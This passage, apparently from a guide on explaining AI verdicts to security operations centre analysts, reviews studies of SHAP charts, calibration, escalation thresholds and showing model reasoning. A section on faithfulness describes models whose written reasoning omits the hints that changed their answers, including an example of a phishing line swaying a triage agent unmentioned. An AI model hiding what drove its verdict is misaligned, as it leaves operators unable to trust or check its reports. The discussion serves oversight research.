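The failed logins add 20 points on their own but 50 when added after the country, because the two together are much more suspicious than either alone. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over every order in which the software could add the features. In the six possible orders, the failed logins add 20, 20, 50, 30, 60 and 60 points, an average of 40. The same calculation gives the country 25 points and the time 5. These three averages and the starting score of 10 add up to 80.

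Thirty features have more than a billion combinations, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample. For models built from decision trees, it can use a faster method called TreeSHAP.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the alert, scores them, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most similar copies the most weight. The formula describes how the score changes for alerts similar to this one. If 35 failed logins would have scored about as high as 40, LIME may give the number of failed logins little weight, while SHAP gives it 40 points because SHAP compares the alert with ordinary logins. Both charts would be correct, but an operator who saw both would probably think one was wrong.

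The chart also depends on which logins the alert is compared with. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of SHAP that differ only in how they fill in missing features. If the software took its replacement values from other failed-login alerts, the number of failures would get hardly any credit, because all those alerts have many failures. A chart should therefore state what it compares the alert with.

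A feature chart also explains only why the classifier gave a login its score. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that SHAP values measure a statistical relationship between features and predictions, so they cannot prove that anyone acted maliciously. The 25 points for a new country mean that this classifier scores such logins higher, which is not evidence that an employee on a business trip did anything wrong.

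### The Sandia deployment

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) reports on a feature chart that researchers from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States put into a live SOC. Eleven analysts took turns handling incidents. When an alert came in about a suspicious PDF or macro, they decided whether to promote the alert to an "event" for deeper investigation. A classifier had already labelled the file malicious, benign or uncertain. The new tool added a TreeSHAP chart of the ten most influential features, with red bars for features that pointed to malware and green bars for those that pointed to a harmless file.

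To avoid interrupting the analysts, the researchers added code to the file-scanning program to log clicks and hovers on the chart. The incident tracking system already recorded who had viewed each alert and whether anyone had promoted it. They collected data for 36 days before the chart's introduction and 43 days afterwards. The SOC already had an older, less readable explanation, so the study compares the chart with that explanation rather than with no explanation at all.

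| | Before the chart | After the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts promoted to events | 9 | 8 |
| Events where someone opened the explanation | 2 | 2 |
| Events where the analyst agreed with the classifier's verdict | 9 of 9 | 6 of 7 |

Nyre-Yu and colleagues conclude that analysts made little use of the tool and that it did not improve their accuracy. The evidence for the first conclusion is good, at least for promoted alerts. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker, because the published data show whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether they were right. People also opened an explanation for only four events across both periods, too few to show an improvement even if the chart was helpful. Events with an opened explanation stayed open for an average of 724 minutes after the change, compared with 85 before, but a single event that lasted about a day accounts for the difference.

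The classifier raised 2,834 alerts during the study, but the analysis covers only the 17 that analysts promoted. Any attack they wrongly dismissed would be among the other 2,817, so the study cannot show whether anyone opened the chart before dismissing an attack, or whether the chart would have helped.

The researchers also sent the analysts a 16-question survey about trust and satisfaction, and one person completed it. *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (2021), an earlier paper on the deployment, nevertheless states in its abstract that the tools increased trust. The 2022 paper says only that they were intended to increase trust.

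### Why the analysts did not open the chart

The classifier's verdict appeared in the analysts' main dashboard, but the chart was inside a collapsible menu in the separate file-scanning program. The researchers held a one-day training session to show people where it was. Not everyone could attend, and some analysts said they didn't use the tool because they had missed the session.

Moving the chart would probably have helped, but the analysts' work did not include checking the classifier's reasoning. They had several detection tools, which often gave conflicting results, and they could look at the suspicious file itself. Working out why one tool had flagged the file was a slow way to decide what to do about it. The analysts also seemed to trust the classifier already.

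The chart was also hard to use as evidence. One feature was named "pdf text keyword view", but nothing linked it to the words in the PDF that had triggered it, so an analyst who wanted to see them had to open the file and search. Ndichu and colleagues likewise list weak integration with other tools and explanations that do not match analysts' concepts among the lasting obstacles to explainable AI in SOCs.

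Nyre-Yu and colleagues then interviewed three people who maintained the classifier. The chart was more useful to them, because their job includes finding wrong predictions and deciding which features to add. All three said it lacked a confidence score. The ten bars could also mislead, because the classifier used hundreds of features and the rest might together support the opposite prediction.

The interviews also showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' verdicts more than the model's, while the analysts mostly agreed with the model. If the maintainer retrains the model on those verdicts, some of its own mistakes will enter its training data with an analyst's approval.

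### Interviews and demonstrations

Suh, Li and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory used SHAP and LIME to highlight words in computer code that had influenced a classifier (*More Questions than Answers?*, 2024). The two methods sometimes contradicted each other, with SHAP marking a word as strong support for the verdict and LIME marking the same word as strong evidence against it. This confused users, and some analysts expected the methods to correct the classifier's mistakes by themselves. One user did ask, with good reason, whether the model should rely on words such as "print", which appear in all sorts of programs. Users said that any explanation increased their confidence in the AI, although they struggled to understand the ones they got. These were informal demonstrations, not an experiment.

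Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one Norwegian SOC. They showed participants an alert from a hand-written rule and a similar one from a neural network, with and without SHAP and LIME scores. Participants found the rule's alert easier to understand and did not expect either kind to save time. One liked that the charts showed "values (features) I never would have thought of checking". But a chart does not show whether an unexpected feature is a new clue to the attack or a quirk of the training data. Many participants wanted more detail about the model, whereas most of the analysts Rastogi and colleagues interviewed wanted evidence and next steps. Eriksson and Grov did not measure accuracy.

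### More confidence but no more accuracy

Studies of explanations in security often measure only what people think of the explanations. For example, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026) used self-reports from 15 people and left measures of reliance to future work.

The experiment in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* comes from fraud detection and other kinds of risk assessment, but it measured accuracy and included cases with no explanation. Researchers from Feedzai, a fraud detection company, and the University of Porto had 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, make 3,735 judgements. The cases included card payments, loan applications and health risks in pregnancy. Participants chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence. The display differed only in the version of SHAP behind the chart.

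None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. Compared with no explanation, they multiplied the odds of a correct decision by between 0.76 and 1.19, but these estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm. All eight raised the odds of a higher confidence rating, by between 2% and 58%, and three raised them by about half or more.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found that people were much more likely to be wrong when the model's score was wrong. Some of those cases were no doubt hard for everybody, but the same pattern would appear if people relied on the wrong scores. The charts made people more confident but did not help them avoid these errors.

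One of the three versions that raised confidence most was a counterfactual form of SHAP, which compares the case with altered copies that would have led to a different result. Participants still saw a bar chart, so the experiment did not test a written counterfactual like the one in the failed-login example.

### Comparing rationales and counterfactuals

A counterfactual describes a change to the alert that would have changed the verdict. It can suggest what to check. If the new country was decisive, for example, the operator should find out whether the employee is travelling. A counterfactual can also expose a weakness in the classifier. If the same 40 failed logins would have scored only 38 from the usual country, an attacker who rents a server there can keep guessing passwords without triggering an alert.

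In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) compared counterfactuals with other kinds of explanation in a simulated SOC dashboard. The others included rationales of two or three sentences and a hybrid that showed a confidence bar with a rationale participants could open. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a security background each classified 16 alerts, four with each kind of explanation, as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand.

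| | Confidence | Rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Average time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Reported workload (out of 100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| "Trust calibration" (out of 100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Participants changed their first answer | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Accuracy was significantly higher with either the hybrid or the counterfactual than with the confidence display or the rationale, and the differences were large. The gap between the hybrid and the counterfactual was not significant, at about four of the 96 judgements made with each.

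But nobody judged alerts without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show that any of these displays is better than none. The confidence bar might have made people worse at judging alerts. Rajhans also does not report how often the AI was right. If it was right on 85% of the alerts, someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored above all four averages.

The counterfactuals may have helped because they gave operators useful facts about the alert, which a confidence bar does not. In one example, the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address had not been on a known threat list, from which the operator learns that the address is on the list. To test whether the counterfactual form itself helps, an experiment would have to compare it with a plain statement that the address is on the list.

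The "trust calibration" score came from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so a higher score may only mean that people trusted the AI more, not that they were better at trusting it when it was right and doubting it when it was wrong. Rajhans also defines a "justified" change of answer as any change made after reading the explanation, which could include changes for the worse.

Half of the participants were students, and Rajhans is a senior manager at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. Participants spent about 20 seconds on each alert, whereas real triage takes minutes. The results are a good reason to test counterfactuals in a SOC, but it is too early to expect 82% accuracy there.

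Rajhans also reports that novices tended to trust the written rationales too much. These rationales followed a fixed template. The reasoning that language models write for themselves raises further problems, which the next section covers.

### Calibrated scores

When confidence scores are calibrated, about 80% of the alerts scored 80% are real attacks. A SOC can check this by grouping past alerts by score and counting the real attacks in each group. If only 55 of 100 alerts with scores around 80% were real, the classifier is overconfident and the console should show about 55% instead.

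Software can make this correction without changing the classifier. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into observed frequencies. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls, which makes it more flexible, but it needs more data.

A calibrated score can still be useless. If 20 of every 1,000 alerts are real, a classifier that scores every alert at 2% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the 20. Calibration can also fail when attackers change their methods or the SOC adds a new source of alerts.

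The SOC also needs correct verdicts for alerts that the AI closed. If it checks only the alerts that analysts escalated, it can't tell whether low scores are accurate. Reviewing the random sample of closures recommended earlier would show this.

Most people do not notice when an AI's confidence scores are wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people guessed which city a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Only 26% of the people in the 80% group recognised that the AI was overconfident. That group accepted 41% of the AI's wrong suggestions, compared with 28% in the group with calibrated scores, and the AI improved their accuracy by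 7 percentage points instead of 12.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback on their answers. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions but rejected more correct ones, and did no better overall. Correcting the scores is therefore better than warning operators about them.

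### When to escalate

Even a perfectly calibrated score is not a decision. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed attack:

- Escalating wastes effort only if the alert is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*.
- Closing does harm only if the attack is real, so its expected cost is *pM*.

Escalating has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). This threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of both costs. It follows from the general rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, set out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001).

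| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Escalate above |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 5 times as high | 16.7% |
| 10 times as high | 9.1% |
| 20 times as high | 4.8% |
| 100 times as high | 1.0% |

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Many classifiers use 50% unless someone changes it. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, notes that this default is most likely not the best choice.

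The formula assumes that investigating a real attack costs nothing extra. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses a version in which a review costs the same whatever it finds, so the threshold is the cost of the review divided by the loss it prevents. If that loss is ten times the cost of the review, the threshold is 10% instead of 9.1%, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about what a missed attack costs.

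A SOC also needs time to investigate everything above the threshold. If it lacks that time, each false alarm delays the investigation of a real attack, so *F* includes the harm from that delay as well as the analyst's time, and the threshold should rise. The threshold should also differ between machines, because missing an attack on the payroll server is much worse than missing one on a spare laptop.

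Calibration matters most near the escalation threshold. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) makes this point about weather forecasts, which have to be accurate where a small change in the probability would change the decision. If a SOC's threshold is 9%, scoring an alert at 80% when the true probability of an attack is 55% hardly matters, because analysts should escalate it either way. Scoring an alert at 5% when the true probability is 12% is a much bigger problem, because analysts would not escalate it when they should. Such errors are hard to detect. If a SOC checked 200 alerts with similar low scores and found 18 attacks, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 6% to 14%.

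### Why "30% likely" invites the wrong decision

Suppose that another failed-login alert has a calibrated score of 30%, and that a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. Closing the alert would be a mistake, but an operator who sees "30% likely to be an attack" may well close it because it is probably harmless. Closing 100 such alerts would miss 30 attacks, which would do as much harm as 300 false alarms, while escalating them all would produce 70 false alarms.

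In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated this kind of mistake without human subjects, using two classifiers and a public dataset of network traffic. They compared three thresholds for escalating an alert: a raw score of 50%, a raw score of 70% and a calibrated score of 1/11. They scored each threshold by its errors, counting each miss as ten false alarms.

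| Rule | Misses, logistic regression | Cost | Misses, random forest | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, 50% | 23,693 | 249,889 | 27,400 | 286,034 |
| Raw score, 70% | 32,490 | 334,185 | 27,509 | 282,771 |
| Calibrated score, 1/11 | 2,286 | 43,256 | 77 | 18,777 |

The lower threshold reduced the total cost by 83% for one classifier and 93% for the other, even though it produced about 6,000 to 7,400 more false alarms than the 50% rule. This shows how much the default threshold can raise the total cost. But Chowdhury and Tanvir present the three rules as three interfaces and conclude that the interface matters as much as the model. The simulation assumes that people who see raw scores would escalate only above 70%, and that people who see the recommended threshold would always follow it. These assumptions need to be tested in an experiment. They had designed one for 25 students and 15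 practitioners but had not carried it out.

The proposed display also has a fault. It labels an alert "high uncertainty" if its score is between 45% and 55%, and escalates it as a precaution, but with a threshold of 9% the system would escalate that alert anyway. An alert scored at 9%, where the decision is close, would be labelled "low uncertainty".

Experts do not always use calibrated scores well either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, who told radiologists that an AI's probabilities were well calibrated. Many still overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own.

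Small language models can fail in a similar way. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six of them for the probability of an event and then for a decision with stated costs. Without further training, the models often chose an action that did not follow from the probability they had just given, and their probabilities shifted when the costs appeared. A SOC that runs a small model on its own hardware should therefore use ordinary software, not the model, to calculate the threshold and compare the probability with it.

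For the operator, the console could put the score next to the threshold and the evidence behind it:

```
30% likely to be an attack       escalate above 9%
Past alerts with similar scores: 118 of 400 were real
Not checked: employee's travel, device used
```

The 9% should apply to the operator's own estimate after any further checks, because the operator may have information that the classifier lacks. Suppose the employee is travelling, every attempt came from their own phone, and this combination is 20 times as common among harmless alerts as among attacks. The odds of an attack then fall from 3:7 to 3:140, a probability of about 2%, so the operator can close the alert.

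## Showing the model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a console can show operators that text. None of the main experiments on this used security analysts. The best comparison suggests that reading the reasoning helps people accept correct answers but does not help them catch wrong ones.

### Raw reasoning, summaries and later explanations

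OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, explains that these models generate "reasoning tokens", small pieces of text, before they respond. This helps them plan, use tools and consider alternatives. A console can show this raw reasoning, a summary of it, or an explanation that a model writes after the answer. For the invoice alert, with invented wording, they might look like this:

| Text | How it is produced | The invoice alert |
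|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | The model writes it before answering | "Sandbox timed out, so I haven't seen the page. Could retry. No matches in the feed though, and the wording is ordinary. Probably a slow server. Close." |
| Summary | A model, often a different one, shortens the raw reasoning | "Checked the link and the domain, found nothing malicious and closed the alert." |
| Later explanation | A model gets the alert and the verdict, and explains why the verdict is right | "This is a routine invoice from a domain with a clean reputation." |

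A model can write an explanation after the verdict without access to any of the original reasoning, whether the verdict is right or wrong. Researchers often call the raw reasoning a "reasoning trace", but this differs from the trace of an agent's actions, which includes what the tools returned.

Operators rarely see a model's raw reasoning. Anthropic hides it by default on Claude 5 and later models, and developers who opt in get a summary. Anthropic's *extended thinking*, a 2025 guide to earlier models, explains that a different model writes the summary and that customers who need the full text must contact the sales team. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the company's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, return their raw reasoning, but the models it hosts do not. A SOC that wants raw reasoning will therefore probably have to run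 an open-weight model. A SOC that buys a finished product should ask whether the on-screen explanation is raw reasoning, because this is hard to tell from reading it.

### The false trust experiment

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared these kinds of text with each other and with no explanation. They recruited high school graduates online and showed them problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, so they had to depend on what they were shown.

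Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people:

- One group saw only the answer.
- One also saw DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning.
- One saw a summary of that reasoning by another model.
- One saw a later explanation of why the answer was correct.
- One saw reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

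The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Someone who accepts five answers, two of them wrong, has a false trust of 40%.

| | Answer only | Raw reasoning | Summary | Reasons for | Reasons for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False trust | 47.3% | 41.9% | 43.6% | 43.9% | 40.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 54.2% | 54.0% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 46.9% |
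| Right answers accepted | 60.4% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| Correct judgements overall | 53.1% | 60.5% | 57.5% | 58.0% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues state that raw reasoning and later explanations increased false trust compared with no explanation, but in their own figures false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. They attribute this to that group's limited knowledge, which gave them little basis for judging the answer. That is probably true, and the group's judgements were barely better than guesses, but it also means that the explanations were of some use to the other groups.

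People accepted 54% of the wrong answers whether or not they saw the model's raw reasoning. Seeing it reduced false trust only because they accepted more of the right answers. The redesigned Magentic-UI display had much the same effect as the raw reasoning.

False trust also depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. In this experiment, someone who accepted everything would have had a false trust of 50%. An operator who approves 200 closures, 10 of them wrong, has a false trust of only 5% despite catching no errors. A SOC that uses this measure should also report the share of wrong closures that operators accept.

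### Why reasons for and against did best

An explanation that only supports the model's answer gives the reader no grounds for rejecting that answer. Adding arguments against the answer shows the reader specific places where it could have gone wrong. Palod and colleagues compare presenting both sides to peer review, in which reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else weighs them.

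People shown reasons for and against an answer seem to have chosen slightly better which answers to accept, rather than simply becoming warier. The published rates imply that this group and the answer-only group each accepted 110 of 192 answers. Of those 110, 65 were right in the group shown both sides, compared with 58 in the answer-only group.

Seven answers are not many, however. The researchers compared the two-sided group with each of the others on overall accuracy, wrong answers accepted and right answers accepted. Only two of these twelve comparisons were statistically significant. The two-sided group was more accurate than the answer-only group, and it accepted fewer wrong answers than the group that saw only reasons in favour. The paper also reports a simpler comparison of the percentages, which cannot rule out chance even for these two differences. The two-sided group's overall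 accuracy was practically the same as that of the group shown raw reasoning.

The arguments against an AI's answer can also be empty. In the example the paper prints, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its solution was that a symmetry rule "might be misapplied" and that the calculation could contain various errors, though it had none of them. An operator who reads such warnings on every correct closure will soon stop reading them.

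People's ratings were a poor guide to which text to show. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the raw reasoning. But a different model had written that explanation from the question and the answer alone, so it contained no information about how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answer. When people found the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful.

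### Contradictions are easier to spot than missing steps

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice errors in the reasoning itself. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture of a social situation with a short description, a model's reasoning about it and a moral verdict. The researchers either left the reasoning intact or planted one error, then asked the workers whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

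| | Intact | Missing step | Contradiction | Invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an error | 16% | 39% | 69% | 66% |
| Agreement with the verdict (out of 7) | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

A contradiction or an invented detail appears in the text, but readers can spot a missing step only if they know it should be there. This is a problem for a SOC, where skipped checks can be the main failure, as in the university SOC's SQL injection case.

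Operators would probably do worse than these figures suggest, because nobody asks them whether the reasoning contains an error. People also seem to have reported errors partly because they disagreed with the verdict. When the verdict contradicted the benchmark's label, 27% reported an error in intact reasoning, compared with 4% when it matched. When the verdict matched, only 31% noticed a missing step. An operator who already thinks the invoice email is harmless may similarly miss a gap in reasoning that reaches the same verdict.

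Trust and detection were negatively correlated (−0.45), but noticing an error may have lowered people's trust. The question about trust came last, so the correlation does not show that trust made people careless. People who missed a planted error gave an average trust rating of 3.1, close to the 3.2 for intact reasoning, while those who caught one gave 2.0. A SOC therefore cannot use trust ratings to find out whether its operators are missing errors.

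Confident words in the reasoning, such as "definitely" and "obvious", slightly reduced the share of people who reported an error, from 47% with neutral wording to 41%, but did not change their trust. A SOC can easily instruct its agent to leave such words out.

Park and colleagues also asked models to check the reasoning, and missing steps were again the hardest errors to find. The models caught 31% of the missing steps when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt described the types of error, with a false alarm rate of 20% in both cases. With a prompt aimed only at missing steps, they caught 90% but also raised false alarms on half of the intact examples. A SOC could give the checking model its list of expected checks for each type of alert.

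### Diagrams and plain steps

Raw reasoning can also be too long to read. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens on maths questions, which would take perhaps 45 minutes to read. The system uses a second model to sort the reasoning into phases, such as "initial solution" and "verification", and summarise each one. It shows the phases as nested blocks or a timeline, and users can click through to the original text.

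Eighteen people each used the blocks, the timeline and plain text, with a different puzzle for each format. Seventeen preferred one of the diagrams to plain text. People reported less workload with both diagrams and far more accurately estimated how much of the reasoning was verification, though the diagrams displayed that share directly. When asked to find the point where the model became confident in its answer, 13 people succeeded with the blocks, 11 with plain text and only 8 with the timeline.

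The study could not show whether diagrams help people judge answers, because the puzzles were too easy. One asked how many clips Natalia had sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May, which most people can work out without a model's reasoning. With plain text and with the blocks, 17 of the 18 participants judged the answer's correctness accurately (94%), and with the timeline 16 did (89%). A display better than plain text could therefore have gained at most one more correct judgement. Felder and colleagues acknowledge that the questions were easy to verify, but they still suggest that such diagrams calibrate trust, which this experiment could not establish.

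A simple list of steps may be better than an elaborate structure. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people, recruited through announcements in university classes, look for planted errors in six formats:

| Format | Chose it as their favourite | Found the planted error | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
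| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Most common of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A reusable template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

The false alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably correspond to about two and five people, so the differences in false alarms are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The gap in finding errors between the plain steps and the plan is much larger, but Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, so the wording and the planted errors differed as well as the layout. Participants also knew they were looking for errors.

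### Does the reasoning reflect what decided the answer?

A model's written reasoning only partly reflects what determined its answer, and how much depends on the model and on what influenced the answer. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" if it does reflect this. They usually test for faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

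*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions with hints. When a hint changed the answer, the least faithful model acknowledged it 40% of the time and the most faithful 90%. Young cites an earlier test by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. These rates are approximate, because different ways of scoring the same responses changed the overall rate by up to 13 percentage points. Newer models may behave differently.

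A phishing email can contain hints too. If the invoice email includes the line "This message has been checked by IT security", the agent may close the alert because of that line but mention only the domain in its written reasoning.

Young also searched for keywords that acknowledged the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the raw reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. An operator who sees only the answer and its stated reasons may therefore miss an influence that the raw reasoning shows.

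Even when the reasoning mentions everything relevant, it is hard to tell which parts mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this for small models solving maths problems. They restarted the model 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and counted how often it reached its original answer:

importance of a step = chance of that answer after the step − chance before it

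In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error and should check. The first statement made no difference, but the second raised the chance of the final answer from 52% to 94%. The wording didn't indicate which check was important, and language models asked to pick out the important steps did far worse than would have been possible with perfect knowledge.

A SOC that runs its own model could use this method on a serious missed attack. Suppose the maintainers restart the invoice agent 50 times just before "Probably a slow server" and 50 times just after it, supplying the recorded tool results each time. If the agent closes the alert in 20 of the first 50 runs and 45 of the second, that sentence raised the chance of closure from 40% to 90%, so the maintainers know what to fix. A hundred runs are too many for routine triage but reasonable for an attack that got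 through.

Even perfectly faithful reasoning would not be enough for an operator to judge whether a verdict is correct, because a model can accurately describe how it reached a wrong one. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds no consistent link between how faithful a model's reasoning is and whether its answer is correct.

### The case for showing it anyway

Unfaithful reasoning can still contain useful warnings. In the invoice example, the raw text includes "I haven't seen the page", which ought to stop anyone from accepting the closure. The log records the timeout, but only the reasoning suggests that the model attributed it to a slow server.

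Operators should give more weight to worrying sentences in the model's written reasoning than to reassuring ones. If the reasoning includes "I haven't seen the page", the operator has good reason to reopen the alert, even if this had no effect on the verdict. Operators should not close an alert because the reasoning includes "The domain is clean", since they can look at the domain result directly. Reasoning that doesn't mention a problem is very weak evidence that there is none.

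Software could search the reasoning behind closed alerts for phrases such as "timed out", "could not" and "I'll assume", and add the matching alerts to those that people review, so that nobody has to read all the reasoning. This would find only the problems that the model wrote down, so it should supplement the search for failed checks in the log.

### What to show for three tasks

No study has tested these choices with security analysts, so they are a starting point for a SOC's own tests.

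| Task | What to show | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject a closure | No reasoning at first, only evidence and failed checks | The operator has minutes and can judge the evidence directly |
| Approve an action that is hard to undo | Reasons for and against | The operator needs grounds for refusing |
| Find out why the agent missed an attack | Raw reasoning, next to the trace | The reader already suspects a fault and has time |

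For closures, the false trust experiment gives some support for hiding the reasoning. People who said they immediately knew the answer to a problem judged the AI correctly 80% of the time when they saw only its answer, compared with 64% when they also saw its raw reasoning. These subgroups were small, but an analyst who can open the email and the sign-in records is probably more like these people than like those who had no idea. Banstola and colleagues left the final decision to analysts partly because triage depended on local knowledge, which a model cannot supply by writing more. The interface can let operators open the reasoning after they record a verdict.

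An argument for and against is worth the extra reading time before an action such as disabling an account. To keep out empty warnings, the console should require every reason to point to a record, or to a check that nobody has made:

```
Proposed action: disable account finance-07
For      sign-in from a new country           sign-in log, 14:02
         new rule forwards mail outside       mail log, 14:12
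Against  account runs the payroll software    asset register
         owner not contacted                  no call recorded
```

As with other approvals, the operator should form a view before seeing the proposal.

A summary is a fallback for all three tasks, because it is too vague to replace the evidence and may leave out the expressions of doubt that an investigator is looking for. But the provider of a hosted model may supply only a summary. If so, the SOC should turn summaries on before the agent goes live, store them with the trace, and label them as summaries that another model may have written.

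## Keeping operators attentive when most outputs are correct

An operator who has just approved two hundred correct closures can miss a wrong one even with the right evidence on the screen. One reason is automation bias, which *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In the invoice case, a biased operator sees the timeout but trusts the verdict anyway. Another reason is complacency, where the operator does not look at the evidence because the agent is usually right and there is other work to do. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports that inexperience, high workload and consistently reliable systems all encourage complacency.

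The third reason is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a target more often when it is rare. The usual example is baggage screening, where screeners who rarely see a weapon tend to stop searching each bag too soon. An operator may likewise stop checking the invoice alert before reaching the timeout.

### Why a better AI can be harder to check

Suppose an agent wrongly closes 100 of 1,000 alerts and the operator catches 70 of those errors. A new version makes only 10 errors, but the operator has got used to seeing correct closures and catches only four. The share of errors the operator misses doubles from 30% to 60%.

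The SOC is still better off, with six uncaught errors instead of 30. But if the new version had made 50 errors and the operator had caught 40% of them, 30 would have got through, as many as with the old version.

The share caught can also fall when operators are as attentive as ever, because the errors that remain may be harder to spot. For Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. They caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, and 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Here is what those rates would mean for an invented AI that improves by eliminating the two easier kinds:

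| Type of error | Share caught | Old AI: errors | Old AI: caught | New AI: errors | New AI: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | 50 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong year or category | 77% | 30 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Reporting rule misapplied | 31% | 20 | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| Total | | 100 | 70 | 20 | 6 |

The share of errors caught falls from 70% to about 31%, even though operators are no less careful. Similarly, an agent that no longer misreads addresses may still treat a missing reputation record as a clean one, which is harder to notice.

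### Extra effort, attitudes and missed errors

Each person in this experiment checked ten figures. The researchers had written all the "AI" suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Half the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect.

Bengio and colleagues accurately cite the result as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when doing so takes extra effort. They omit that the people who had to type a value also rejected fewer correct suggestions and were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%). The extra work discouraged good and bad rejections alike, which would leave a SOC worse off if a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm. A console should therefore let an operator reopen a closed alert with one click and ask for the reason afterwards.

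People with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Only 1,230 of the participants completed the attitude survey. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference.

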